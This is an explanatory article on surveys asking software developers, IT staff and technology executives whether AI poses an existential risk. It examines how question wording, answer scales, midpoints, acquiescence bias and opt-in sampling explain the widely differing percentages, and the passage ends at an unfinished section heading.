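# What software developers say about existential risk from AI, and how question wording changes the answer

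## The question, the people asked and the terms used

Since 2018, survey firms and software companies have asked programmers, IT staff and technology executives whether artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. The share who agree has ranged from under a fifth to about two thirds.

Three surveys show that range. Spiceworks Ziff Davis, which runs an online community for IT workers, polled 1,400 technology professionals, and 49% called AI an existential threat to humanity (Nextgov, *49% of Tech Pros Believe AI Poses ‘Existential Threat’ to Humanity*). JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked developers in 2023 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Fewer than a fifth worried that it would turn hostile to humans (JetBrains, *Artificial Intelligence*). In Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears*,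 67% of 114 chief information officers, who are in charge of their organisations' technology, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Each firm asked different people about a different statement, so these three figures do not measure the same opinion. A developer could think hostile AGI unlikely and still want governments to guard against it.

### Existential risk, and existential threats to a job

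The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can endure. Genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can recover from it. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk is the narrower term, since people could survive and still lose control of their future for good.

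Bostrom kept probability separate from both scales. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. This is now known to be impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk because nobody could rule it out at the time. By that standard, a survey respondent who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 60% can both agree that AI poses an existential risk.

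Among programmers, "existential" often refers to work. When OpenAI and Anthropic released models in February 2026 that could write, test and debug code with little help, Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) described an online "existential crisis among software engineers", which was about their work. In November, Hale's *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer* (2026) reported a fear about work among junior developers. "Extinction" can also refer to jobs, as when one executive in the Gartner survey feared the "mass extinction of current jobs".

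On Bostrom's grid, the end of programming as a paid occupation would be an endurable loss, since he puts even a global recession in that category. The Spiceworks survey results cover both senses of "existential threat". In that survey, 51% said AI would put IT jobs at risk and 49% saw a threat to humanity. A reader who sees only the phrase "existential threat" in a headline cannot tell which result it reports. Gartner avoided this problem by including a version of Bostrom's definition in its question.

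### The CAIS statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the sentence that Gartner's executives endorsed. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Philosophers, economists, climate scientists and pandemic specialists also signed, but leaders from Meta did not.

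The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote the sentence for people to sign. According to its *Statement on AI Risk*, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would "open up discussion" and show how many others shared the concern. A short text suits that purpose because people can sign it even if they disagree about how or when AI might cause extinction, or how likely that is. Survey writers then asked respondents how far they agreed with the sentence.

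The results depend heavily on who is answering. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports responses to the same sentence from several groups. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with it. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience of a public talk in March 2026 where Soares was to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Before the talk started, 93% agreed. The surveys also differ in date and setting, so the group alone may not explain the whole spread.

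### Developers, administrators, executives and others

News reports often group several occupations together as "tech workers" or "experts". Software developers write programs. IT administrators keep an organisation's computers, networks and accounts running, and often choose what it buys. Technology executives, such as chief information officers, set budgets and strategy and may not have written code for years. AI researchers study how to build AI systems and publish what they find. In 2023, 2,778 of them answered a survey that included questions on extinction. Some AI researchers work at AI companies, but many work at universities, and AI companies also employ lawyers and salespeople. The general public includes small numbers of people from all these groups.

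News reports use different labels for the people who answer Spiceworks' annual survey. A single Nextgov article called the 1,400 respondents "tech pros", "technologists" and "IT professionals". Redmond Channel Partner's *IT Budgets To Increase Despite Slowdown in Hiring* (2022) described the 968 respondents to another edition as "IT buyers". An IT buyer may never have written a program, so the 49% figure is poor evidence about software developers.

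Even the term "developer" has no fixed definition. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. Until 2025, respondents could describe themselves as developers by profession. Stack Overflow dropped that option in 2026, so Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) had to use people who create code as a primary part of their job instead. Such samples also include some AI specialists. OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy observatory, explains in *Stack Overflow Survey* that it looks for them among roughly 70,000 respondents a year by their job description, which since 2015 has included data scientist and machine learning expert.

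Developers' views are of interest because developers build software on top of AI models and use those models in their own work. Salivio (2026) reported in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* that the job site DevITJobs gathered 15,729 responses for a report on European IT work, and that 94% of respondents said their workplace already used AI tools. Few other workers see as much of what these systems do well and where they fail, and developers also have some say in what gets built.

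Using AI tools at work does not make developers forecasters of AI risk. Whether a future system could end or permanently cripple humanity depends on how companies train it, whether anyone can control it and what governments do. Fixing an AI tool's mistakes in a web application teaches little about any of these. Developers can also use AI tools without understanding them. In a 2023 survey of 267 IT professionals by the software company SolarWinds, only 22% said they fully understood how AI tools work, according to Digiworld's *Just a fifth of IT professionals say they fully understand*. Most of them did not yet use AI daily, so the figure is dated, but daily use since then has not necessarily taught people how a model works internally.

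AI researchers know more about how the systems work, but their forecasts have problems too. Kestin and Soares point out that understanding the technical difficulties could raise researchers' estimates, while people who think the dangers are serious may avoid the career, which would lower the estimates. A survey of developers is best read as evidence of what the profession thinks, and perhaps of what it would support or refuse to build.

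### Agreement items and the agree share

Most of the surveys use agreement items, in which respondents rate how far they agree or disagree with a statement. Kestin and Soares used the CAIS statement this way, with a five-point scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". The middle option on such a scale, the midpoint, is usually labelled "neither agree nor disagree" or "neutral". If 40 of 100 developers agree with a statement, 35 choose the midpoint and 25 disagree, the headlines "60% do not agree" and "75% do not disagree" are both correct.

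The agree share is the percentage of people who choose any agree option. It combines strong and weak agreement, so the 93% at the Harvard talk includes 73% who agreed strongly and 20% who agreed less firmly. It also depends on the base, which is the set of people counted as 100%. If 10 of 100 respondents skip a question and 40 agree, the agree share is 40% of all respondents and 44% of those who answered. The base can also shrink in less visible ways. JetBrains put its AI questions only to developers who chose to carry on after the main part of the questionnaire, so its "less than one-fifth" describes only people with the patience or interest to continue.

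Agreement items are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. An acquiescent respondent might agree both that AI threatens humanity and that people exaggerate its dangers. Researchers measure such effects with wording experiments, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of a question. Half might read that AI will harm humanity, and the other half that it will not. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in the answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

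### Samples and the margin of error

Nearly everyone in the developer surveys was part of an opt-in sample, meaning that they chose to take part after seeing a link or an invitation rather than being drawn at random from a known population. JetBrains advertised its 2023 survey on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and Quora and through its own channels, and asked respondents to pass it on to colleagues. More than 35,000 people responded, and the company kept 26,348 responses after removing suspicious and largely empty questionnaires, according to JetBrains' *Methodology* (2023).

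JetBrains then applied weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known or estimated figures for the population. In its hypothetical example, one respondent represents 180 developers in France. Weighting can correct the mix of countries or programming languages, but it cannot fully correct for unmeasured differences, such as a stronger interest in AI among people who click on the survey link. JetBrains acknowledges that some bias towards users of its own products probably remains.

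A random sample has a different and more tractable problem, sampling error: by luck of the draw, its result will differ somewhat from the result for the whole population. Toss a fair coin 100 times and 54 heads is nothing unusual. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error of a percentage is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the typical distance between the sample's result and the true one, and about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 times that distance. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so pollsters usually quote that case. With 114 respondents, the size of Gartner's survey, it comes to 9.2 percentage points either way. With 5,000 it is 1.4 points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

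The margin-of-error formula covers only chance error. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters, warns in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin does not apply to opt-in surveys, because it assumes that each person had a known chance of selection. AAPOR's guidance calls reporting a margin for such samples "misleading", in a passage that the pollster Gary Langer presented at its 2026 conference (Langer (2026)).

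Even for properly drawn samples, the stated margin of error is too small. *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy, 2024) cites a review of US polls from the 2020 election in which 55% missed the result by more than their stated margin. It also cites a proposal by other researchers to double the margin. Election polls can be checked against the vote count, but there will never be a count of what all the world's developers think about extinction.

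The formula still gives a rough check on the three surveys at the start. If Spiceworks and Gartner had drawn random samples, which is a generous assumption, the 49% would have a margin of error of 2.6 points and the 67% a margin of 8.6, so the two ranges would not overlap. The JetBrains result is about 30 points below the Spiceworks one, a gap far too large to be due to chance in surveys of any reasonable size.

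Apart from the year in which people answered, five parts of a survey can produce gaps of this size:

- the answer options, above all whether there is a midpoint and what happens to the people who choose it
- the claim in the sentence, which may be that a catastrophe is possible, that it will happen, that it worries the respondent or that preventing it deserves priority
- the use of a list, where extinction competes with job losses, privacy and other dangers for a limited number of ticks
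- the request for a probability in place of agreement
- the sample, meaning who received the question and who chose to answer it

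## Statements about dangerous AI put to developers and IT staff

### A threat to humanity, in a survey about budgets

The 49% figure for IT professionals dates from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Spiceworks Ziff Davis surveyed them for *SWZD's Annual Report on IT Budgets and Tech Trends*, also known as the *2023 State of IT*, and asked how much they agreed or disagreed with several statements about AI. The report is mostly about what companies planned to buy, and it ends with advice for technology marketers.

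The company devoted only a few paragraphs of its text to AI. It wrote that more than half of respondents expected AI to create privacy issues or put jobs at risk, and that "some" even thought it could endanger humans. It joked that IT professionals are known to like films about misbehaving AI, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The 49% figure and the exact statement, "innovation in AI presents an existential threat to humanity", are not in those paragraphs and come from press coverage. Neither the company's text nor the coverage gives the share who disagreed or chose the midpoint.

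Spiceworks Ziff Davis attributed some of the six results to narrower groups, but news reports printed all six together, including the 49%, as if they applied to IT professionals in general.

| Statement about AI | Agree | Whom the figure describes, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| It will automate tasks and free time for strategic work | 74% | IT professionals at businesses that use or plan to use AI |
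| It will be a mission-critical part of business strategy | 67% | IT professionals at businesses that use or plan to use AI |
| I will work alongside intelligent robots or machines within five years | 62% | Unclear, though the text gives it directly after the 67% |
| It will create major data privacy issues | 55% | "Respondents" |
| It will put IT jobs at risk | 51% | "Respondents" |
| It presents an existential threat to humanity | 49% | Not stated |

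The 67% excludes people at businesses with no plans for AI, who would presumably have agreed less often. It therefore does not mean that two thirds of all IT professionals thought AI would be critical to their company.

It is harder to tell which group the 49% describes. "Respondents" could mean everyone in the survey or only those asked about AI. The company described its next finding as being about "IT professionals in companies considering AI", which suggests that only they may have been asked the question. If so, nearly half of that group agreed that AI threatened humanity, and the survey has no answers from anyone else.

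The number of respondents is also uncertain. Spiceworks Ziff Davis surveyed more than 1,400 people in North America, Europe, Asia and Latin America, and the press used that number. But the published report covers only the 968 who answered in North America and Europe. The company said in its press release that it would report the other regions separately because it could not fully compare them with earlier years. The 49% probably describes 968 people at most, or about 474 who agreed. In a random sample of 968, the margin of error would be 3.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for 1,400.

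Many of these people were managers. At businesses using or planning to use AI, 79% of senior IT leaders (directors and above) expected AI to be critical to strategy, against 59% of other IT staff. The two groups together came to 67%, which is possible only if senior leaders were about 40% of those answering:

0.4 × 79 + 0.6 × 59 = 67

The three percentages are rounded, which allows for anything from about 35% to 45%. Spiceworks Ziff Davis broke down many of its budget results by region or company size but reported only overall results for the full set of AI statements, so the report doesn't show whether directors or help-desk staff were more inclined to see a threat.

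If the results share one base, at least 23% of respondents agreed both that AI would free people for strategic work and that it threatened humanity, because 74% agreed with the first statement and 49% with the second, which adds up to 123%. A person can consistently think that AI is useful now and will be dangerous later. But the overlap could also come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, since all six statements predict that AI will have a large effect and the published results include no statement to the contrary.

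### How the wording changed in the press

The company's own press release was about IT budgets and did not mention any threat from AI. The 49% became news in October 2022, when Atlas VPN, a firm that sold a service for encrypting internet traffic, put out its own release about the survey. That release, which appeared in Global Security Mag as *49% of IT professionals believe AI poses an existential threat to humanity* (2022), left out that the figure covered only businesses using or planning to use AI. It also contrasted the 49% with "many other experts" who saw AI as a companion. The overlap of at least 23% makes that contrast doubtful, since many respondents probably held both views. The release closed with Atlas VPN's opinion that AI was unlikely to pose an existential threat in the near future.

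Some other outlets then changed Atlas VPN's sentence. Paul's *AI Poses an 'Existential Threat to Humanity,' Say 49% of IT Pros* kept the original phrase in its opening but later used "potential threat to humans". SecurityWorldMarket's *Almost 50% of IT professionals believe AI could be a threat* (2022), published six days before ChatGPT came out, used the softer "could" in its headline. Nextgov also used "could" but named a more specific harm, reporting that 49% said innovations in AI "could lead to human extinction". tcworld magazine, a journal for technical writers, repeated Atlas VPN's text almost word for word.

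Only one of these versions can be the sentence that 49% accepted, and respondents might have answered each one differently. A factory robot that injures a worker "endangers humans", the phrase in the company's own summary, and hardly anyone could disagree that AI might do that. The claim that AI "could lead to human extinction" is true if there is any path to extinction, however unlikely. "Presents an existential threat" sounds more like a danger that already exists.

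The version with "existential threat" is most likely the original wording. Nextgov's reporter had evidently seen the original report, because the article quotes the joke about films, which is missing from Atlas VPN's release. The article and the release also share phrases such as "mission-critical element" and "major data privacy issues", which do not appear in the report's running text. Both most likely took these phrases from the list of statements, and "existential threat to humanity" probably came from there too.

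### Hostile AGI in the JetBrains survey

JetBrains put its statement to software developers in June and July 2023, a year after the Spiceworks survey and within weeks of the CAIS statement. Of the developers surveyed, 77% used ChatGPT. Nearly all must have heard the public argument about whether AI might wipe out humanity, but only 19% agreed with JetBrains's statement.

JetBrains has described this result in two ways. Its survey report says that less than one-fifth of respondents "are worried that AGI will become hostile to humans". *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2023* (2023), the announcement on its blog, says that the same group "believe that AI will become hostile to humans". The announcement changes AGI to AI and presents a worry as a prediction. A developer who sees a 5% chance of hostile AGI might well be worried about it but would not say that it will happen.

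Another statement from the same set is worded differently in the two texts. In the report, 6 out of 10 respondents had security concerns about using AI, while on the blog, 59% "lack trust in AI tools for security reasons". At least one version of each statement must be a paraphrase.

Another result slightly favours the version about worry. Only 13% of respondents were confident that AI would fully write code in place of developers. If the same people answered both questions, at least 6% agreed with the statement on hostile AGI without expecting AI to take over programming. That would be odd if they were predicting AGI, since an AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks could presumably program, but less odd if they were worried about AGI without expecting it.

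Respondents answered on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Neither of JetBrains' written summaries gives the shares who chose the midpoint or disagreed, but the company released the survey's raw data, so anyone can count them. Until someone does, the 19% who agreed give less support than JetBrains suggested for its claim that respondents "appear to have a positive view" of AGI in general. The 81% who did not agree include anyone who chose a neutral answer, and that group may be large. On a different question in the same survey, about a third were unsure whether they would delegate tasks to AI tools. If a third had also been neutral about hostile AGI, 48% would have disagreed with the statement. Even a developer who firmly disagrees may dislike AGI for other reasons, or think that nobody will ever build it.

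The word "hostile" also excludes some fears. An AI system could do enormous damage while pursuing a goal that someone gave it, without ill will towards anyone. A developer who fears such an accident could still disagree that AGI will become hostile.

The AI questions came after the main part of a long questionnaire. JetBrains prepared 544 questions but showed each person only a selection, and it put the average completion time at 30 minutes. JetBrains' *Software Developers on AI* (2025) reports that over 17,000 people answered the AI questions, out of 26,348 in the cleaned sample. The 19% figure therefore leaves out about a third of the sample.

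Those missing answers cannot explain the gap between JetBrains and Spiceworks. Suppose that all of the roughly 9,300 people who did not answer would have agreed. Then, leaving weighting aside:

(0.19 × 17,000 + 9,348) / 26,348 ≈ 48%

Even under this implausibly generous assumption, just below 49% would agree. If 30% of the missing people had agreed, the overall share would be 23%.

### What JetBrains asked after 2023

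JetBrains has run its developer survey every year since, but its 2024 and 2025 reports contain no new figure for hostile AGI. The questionnaires may still have included the statement. The 2024 survey, for example, had more than 600 questions, and its report covered only the highlights.

One of those highlights was that fear of AI "seems to be diminishing". The evidence in JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2024* (2024), which covers 23,262 developers surveyed in May and June of that year, is about employers' policies. Almost 80% of companies allowed third-party AI tools to some extent or had no policy on them, and 11% banned them completely. A company may ban a cloud service to keep its code private and lift the ban when it finds a supplier it trusts, whatever its programmers think about hostile AGI. The 11% also can't be compared directly with the 2023 survey, in which 28% of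 developers said that company policy limited their use of generative AI, because a limit can be much milder than a ban.

For 2025, JetBrains switched to asking developers how they felt about AI's growing role in society. The front page of its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025) advertised "predictions on AGI", but the chapter on AI reported these feelings. JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025) summed up the answers, collected from 24,534 respondents between April and June, as a mix of optimism, curiosity and anxiety. Krill reported in InfoWorld in October 2025 that 29% were hopeful, 22% excited, 17% anxious and 6% fearful.

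Anxious and fearful developers together make up 23%, close to the 19% in 2023. But a developer can feel anxious about AI in society because of schools, elections or unemployment, and one who expects AGI to turn hostile one day may still describe the present mood as hopeful. The similar figures therefore don't show a stable level of fear. In 2025, JetBrains asked about concerns only in relation to AI in software development. The top five answers were the uneven quality of generated code, AI's limited grasp of complex code, privacy and security, damage to developers' own skills, and a lack of context awareness.

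JetBrains' 2026 survey ran from May to July and reached more than 15,000 professional developers. The company's August post on it, *AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. These agents are programs that carry out programming tasks with some independence. The 19% comes from a time when developers mostly knew AI as a chatbot or as a tool that completed lines of code, so it is weak evidence of what they think now.

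### A threat to society

In 2023, SolarWinds asked IT professionals about a threat to society rather than to humanity, and 25% said that AI tools "will eventually pose a threat to society itself", according to Digitalisation World's *Less than half of IT professionals have a positive view of AI*. The article doesn't give the sample size, the answer scale, or the shares who were neutral or disagreed. If the 25% comes from the company's 2023 poll of 267 IT professionals, it represents about 67 people.

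The phrase "society itself" does not specify a harm, and could cover mass unemployment, a flood of false information or human extinction. TechRadar's *Most IT workers are still super suspicious of AI* noted that SolarWinds had not gone into detail about the threat, and mentioned other studies in which workers feared for their jobs. TechRadar also wrote that AI "could" pose a threat, although the result was first reported as "will eventually". Several outlets had made the same change to the Spiceworks statement. This change turns a prediction into a possibility and makes the percentage look low, since readers may wonder why three quarters of IT staff would deny that AI could ever threaten society.

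In the same survey, 44% had a positive view of AI tools, and 48% wanted stricter compliance and governance requirements for them. Since 25% said that AI would threaten society, at least 23% wanted stricter rules without saying so, if everyone answered both questions. Demand for regulation is therefore a poor measure of belief in a catastrophe. An IT department has everyday reasons to want rules, such as keeping customer data out of a chatbot.

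Reports of this result also linked it to popular films. Digitalisation World said the 25% reflected the long history of AI risks in popular media, and a SolarWinds spokesman talked of quelling "the fear that the machines are taking over". Neither SolarWinds nor Spiceworks published any answers about why respondents saw a threat, so the link to films is a guess, though films may well influence what IT staff think. Making that link also makes the answers easier to dismiss.

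SolarWinds (2024) announced the results of the next year's survey, of nearly 700 IT professionals, under the title *AI: Friend or Foe?* and reported more practical worries about data quality, privacy and security. In the full report, 53.6% recognised AI's potential benefits but wanted more tangible proof of its impact (SolarWinds, 2024). People who doubt that AI delivers much may have little reason to fear its power, though they could still fear later versions.

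### Threats to a job in newer surveys

Two large developer surveys from 2025 and 2026 use the word "threat" for something other than existential risk. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 64% of developers did not see AI as a threat to their job, down from 68% the year before.

The 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey includes the statement "AI tools are a threat to my job security", and respondents picked wider dangers from a list of risks. In *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, Greif (2026) reported that job loss came first and that military use also scored high, at a time when the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news. Greif joked that one might dismiss people who warn of Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, as "delusional crackpots".

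The survey drew answers from 7,258 developers. Its organisers warn in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. This could skew answers to a statement on existential risk in either direction, since both enthusiasts and worried people care about AI.

### The results side by side

The table below adds Gartner's survey of chief information officers to the surveys of IT staff and developers. These officers answered one question about a priority and another about how concerned they personally were.

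| Survey | People asked | Statement or question | Agree | Rest of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5&#124;Spiceworks Ziff Davis, June 2022 | Probably at most 968 IT buyers in North America and Europe; the press cited 1,400 worldwide | Innovation in AI presents an existential threat to humanity (wording from press coverage) | 49% | Neutral and disagree shares not given in the report's text or the press |
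| S7&#124;JetBrains, June–July 2023 | Over 17,000 developers who answered the AI questions | AGI will become hostile to humans (reported both as a worry and as a belief) | 19% | Not in the written summaries; raw data available for download |
| S8&#124;Digitalisation World on SolarWinds, 2023 | IT professionals, number not given | AI tools will eventually pose a threat to society itself | 25% | Not given |
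| S22&#124;Gartner, after the CAIS statement of May 2023 | 114 chief information officers | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 67% | 33% did not agree |
| S22&#124;Gartner, same survey | 114 chief information officers | How concerned are you personally about AI as an existential threat? | Does not apply | 72% moderate or slight concern, 19% none, which leaves about 9% with more |

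Comparisons within one survey are the safest, because each company questioned the same sample in the same weeks. IT buyers in the Spiceworks survey were about as likely to agree that AI threatens humanity (49%) as that it threatens IT jobs (51%), though it is unclear exactly which respondents the 49% covers. Developers in the JetBrains survey were about three times as likely to have security concerns as to agree with the statement about hostile AGI.

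Comparing the agree figures between rows is riskier. Agreement fell from 49% in 2022 to 19% in 2023, but the occupation, the statement and the method of recruitment also changed, so the drop is not evidence that technologists became calmer after ChatGPT. The 19% and 25% figures don't confirm each other either, because a threat to society need not involve a hostile machine. The only statement in the table with a clear majority behind it is the one about what the world should do, and most of the executives who answered it were only moderately or slightly concerned themselves.

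## How answers split into agree, neutral and disagree

The agree shares in the table above depend on both the statement each survey used and the answers it offered. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that wording experiments can show that the options matter but usually not which set is best, because a person's true opinion, unlike their age, can't be checked against a record.

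### Majorities for two opposite statements

In an experiment published in 1981, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. In the first group 59.6% agreed, but in the second only 43.2% disagreed, even though anyone who agrees with the first statement should disagree with the second.

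If everyone took a side, the other 56.8% of the second group agreed with their statement too. Each of two opposite claims therefore had a majority behind it. A simple model splits the public into three groups:

- consistently blame individuals: 43.2%
- agree with whichever statement they see: 59.6 − 43.2 = 16.4%
- consistently blame social conditions: 100 − 59.6 = 40.4%

The model's estimate that 16.4% of people would agree with both statements holds only if nobody would disagree with both. If some people would, the share agreeing with both must be larger. People with a consistent view were split about 52 to 48, but a poll using only the first statement would have shown a clear majority blaming individuals.

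Schuman and Presser also tried a forced choice, in which respondents pick one of the two causes. This format has no single statement for an acquiescent person to agree with. A researcher could ask respondents whether they think AI does or does not present an existential threat to humanity. None of the developer surveys described so far published a result from a forced choice like this or from a pair of opposite statements.

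In the Spiceworks survey, 49% of IT professionals agreed that AI is an existential threat. If acquiescence were as strong among them as in the crime experiment, only about 33% would have disagreed with the opposite statement, that AI is not an existential threat. That would be a big correction, but 33% is still well above the 19% who agreed with JetBrains' statement about hostile AGI. At most 19% of the JetBrains respondents can have been people who agree with any statement, because such people would have agreed with this one too.

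### How large acquiescence is now

*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites more than a hundred studies in which some people agreed with almost any assertion. It describes three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people agree because they are polite and dislike friction. Others assume that the researcher believes the statement and defer to the researcher's supposed expertise. Jon Krosnick, one of the paper's authors, proposed the third explanation, which he calls satisficing. Some people answer with as little effort as they can, and because people tend to look for reasons why a claim might be true before they look for reasons against it, someone in a hurry stops before considering the reasons against.

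Politeness and deference probably affect programmers' answers less on a web form than they would in an interview. Haste may affect them more, since JetBrains' questionnaire took half an hour on average.

Recent experiments give different estimates of the size of the effect. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected 2025), tested claims about the 2016 US election, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. A random half of an online sample judged the claim, and the other half judged its denial. On average, the affirmative version made belief in the claims look about 15 percentage points more common. For some conspiracy theories, it raised the apparent number of believers by 50% or more.

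Another team repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from the online platform that Hill and Roberts had used and 3,036 from a higher-quality panel. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports an effect of about 12 points on the original platform and 5 points on the higher-quality panel.

A coding error revealed the difference. Hill and Roberts had reported that the least educated respondents were the most acquiescent. But the survey vendor had recorded the education of 14 people as −3105, and those values had produced the pattern. Without them, people with postgraduate degrees appeared to be the most acquiescent, which contradicted decades of research. On the better panel, education made no difference. The team concluded that the odd result came from inattentive and dishonest respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. Attention checks, which test whether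 people are reading the questions, removed only part of the effect.

Few people are software developers, so when a survey recruits them through a paid panel, even a small number of panel members who falsely claim the job to get paid can make up a good part of the sample. If those people also agree with whatever statement they see, they will raise the share who call AI an existential threat.

An effect of 5 points would lower the Spiceworks figure to 44%. The 5-point and 16-point estimates come from asking the general public about elections and crime, so neither is a proper correction for IT professionals answering a question about AI. Still, they suggest that acquiescence alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap between two surveys.

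Acquiescence may distort comparisons between groups less. If it adds the same amount to the agree share of managers and programmers, the difference between them is still correct. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* acknowledges that the agree/disagree format can inflate agreement, but finds the evidence less clear on whether it distorts the link between people's answers and their other characteristics. Kalton and Schuman think it is often reasonable to assume that such effects cancel out when groups are compared, with some exceptions. The crime experiment was one, because the choice of statement changed how answers varied with education.

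### What "disagree" can mean, and how many options to offer

Even a careful reader may not know which option fits. Saris and colleagues give the example of a person who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person". That person may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or happy only slightly more than half the time. They may even be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak.

Developers can disagree with the statement that AI poses an existential threat for different reasons. They might think AI is harmless, that it is dangerous but could never threaten humanity's survival, or that the threat will come only from systems that don't exist yet. Another developer might be sure the evidence is inconclusive, and so strongly disagree with anyone who states the threat as fact. Even if a survey offers a neutral option, this developer may not choose it.

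"Strongly" is also ambiguous, because some people use it for an extreme position and others for a firmly held one. The 73% of the Harvard audience who strongly agreed with the CAIS statement may have wanted extinction risk at the top of the world's agenda, or may have been certain that it belongs on the agenda.

Saris and colleagues recommend item-specific options, which name the possible answers directly. For example, a survey would ask "How serious a threat to humanity is AI?" and offer answers from "no threat" to "an extreme threat". They compared this format with agree/disagree questions in the European Social Survey, which draws random samples in many countries. Random groups got different formats, and people answered more than one question about the same opinion, so the researchers could estimate how much of the variation in answers came from opinions and how much from error or the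 format. Opinions accounted for much less of the variation in answers to the agree/disagree questions.

Adding more points to an agree/disagree scale does not seem to help. In Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales*, versions with more than the usual five categories were no better, while item-specific scales were much better in most countries. The review *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions* also favours item-specific questions. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters, had recently adopted them. However, Saris and colleagues list several older studies in which the agree/disagree format did as well or slightly better.

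Item-specific options also leave a survey company free to decide which answers count as a yes. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in the output of AI tools, "a huge increase from 31% last year". To reach 87%, the company added up four answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
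| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks, or only when checking the result is easy, might well have chosen "distrust" on an ordinary scale. Excluding those two answers, 23% trusted AI for many tasks, lower than the previous year's 31%. Trust may really have risen, but these figures can't show by how much.

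### When a survey offers a midpoint

Many people choose a middle option when a survey includes one. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments by Presser and Schuman in which offering a midpoint raised the neutral share by 10 to 20 percentage points. In another series, by Kalton and colleagues, the share rose by 15 to 49 points.

Adding a neutral option to a survey can reduce agreement from a majority to less than half, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Suppose that without a midpoint, 60% agree that AI threatens humanity and 40% disagree. If "neither agree nor disagree" is added and a fifth of each side chooses it, 48% agree, 20% are neutral and 32% disagree. Excluding the neutral answers returns agreement to 60%, because 48 is 60% of 80.

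That repair works only if a midpoint draws the same proportion of people from both sides. It did in Presser and Schuman's experiments, but not in two of the three that Kalton and colleagues ran with three-point scales. The result could be lopsided for AI as well, because people who agree only mildly, or only because agreeing is easy, may be more likely to move to the middle than people who are sure the subject is science fiction. Those who disagree could instead be more likely to move, if many of them have never given it much thought.

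Developers may choose the midpoint because they find the arguments about equal or because they have no opinion. Others may not know whether "threat" means a likely outcome or just a conceivable one. By the eightieth question, some may be choosing the middle option every time.

Surveys could separate these people fairly cheaply:

- A "don't know" option next to the midpoint gives people without an opinion somewhere else to go.
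- To test for unclear wording, a company could define "existential threat" for a random half of its respondents. If fewer people choose the midpoint in that half, the phrase was part of the problem.
- A follow-up question could ask neutral respondents which way they lean, or why they chose the middle. Someone with a balanced view should be able to name a consideration on each side.
- Very fast answers, or the same answer to every question on a page, suggest low effort, although a quick respondent may just have made up their mind long ago.

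### When a survey offers "don't know"

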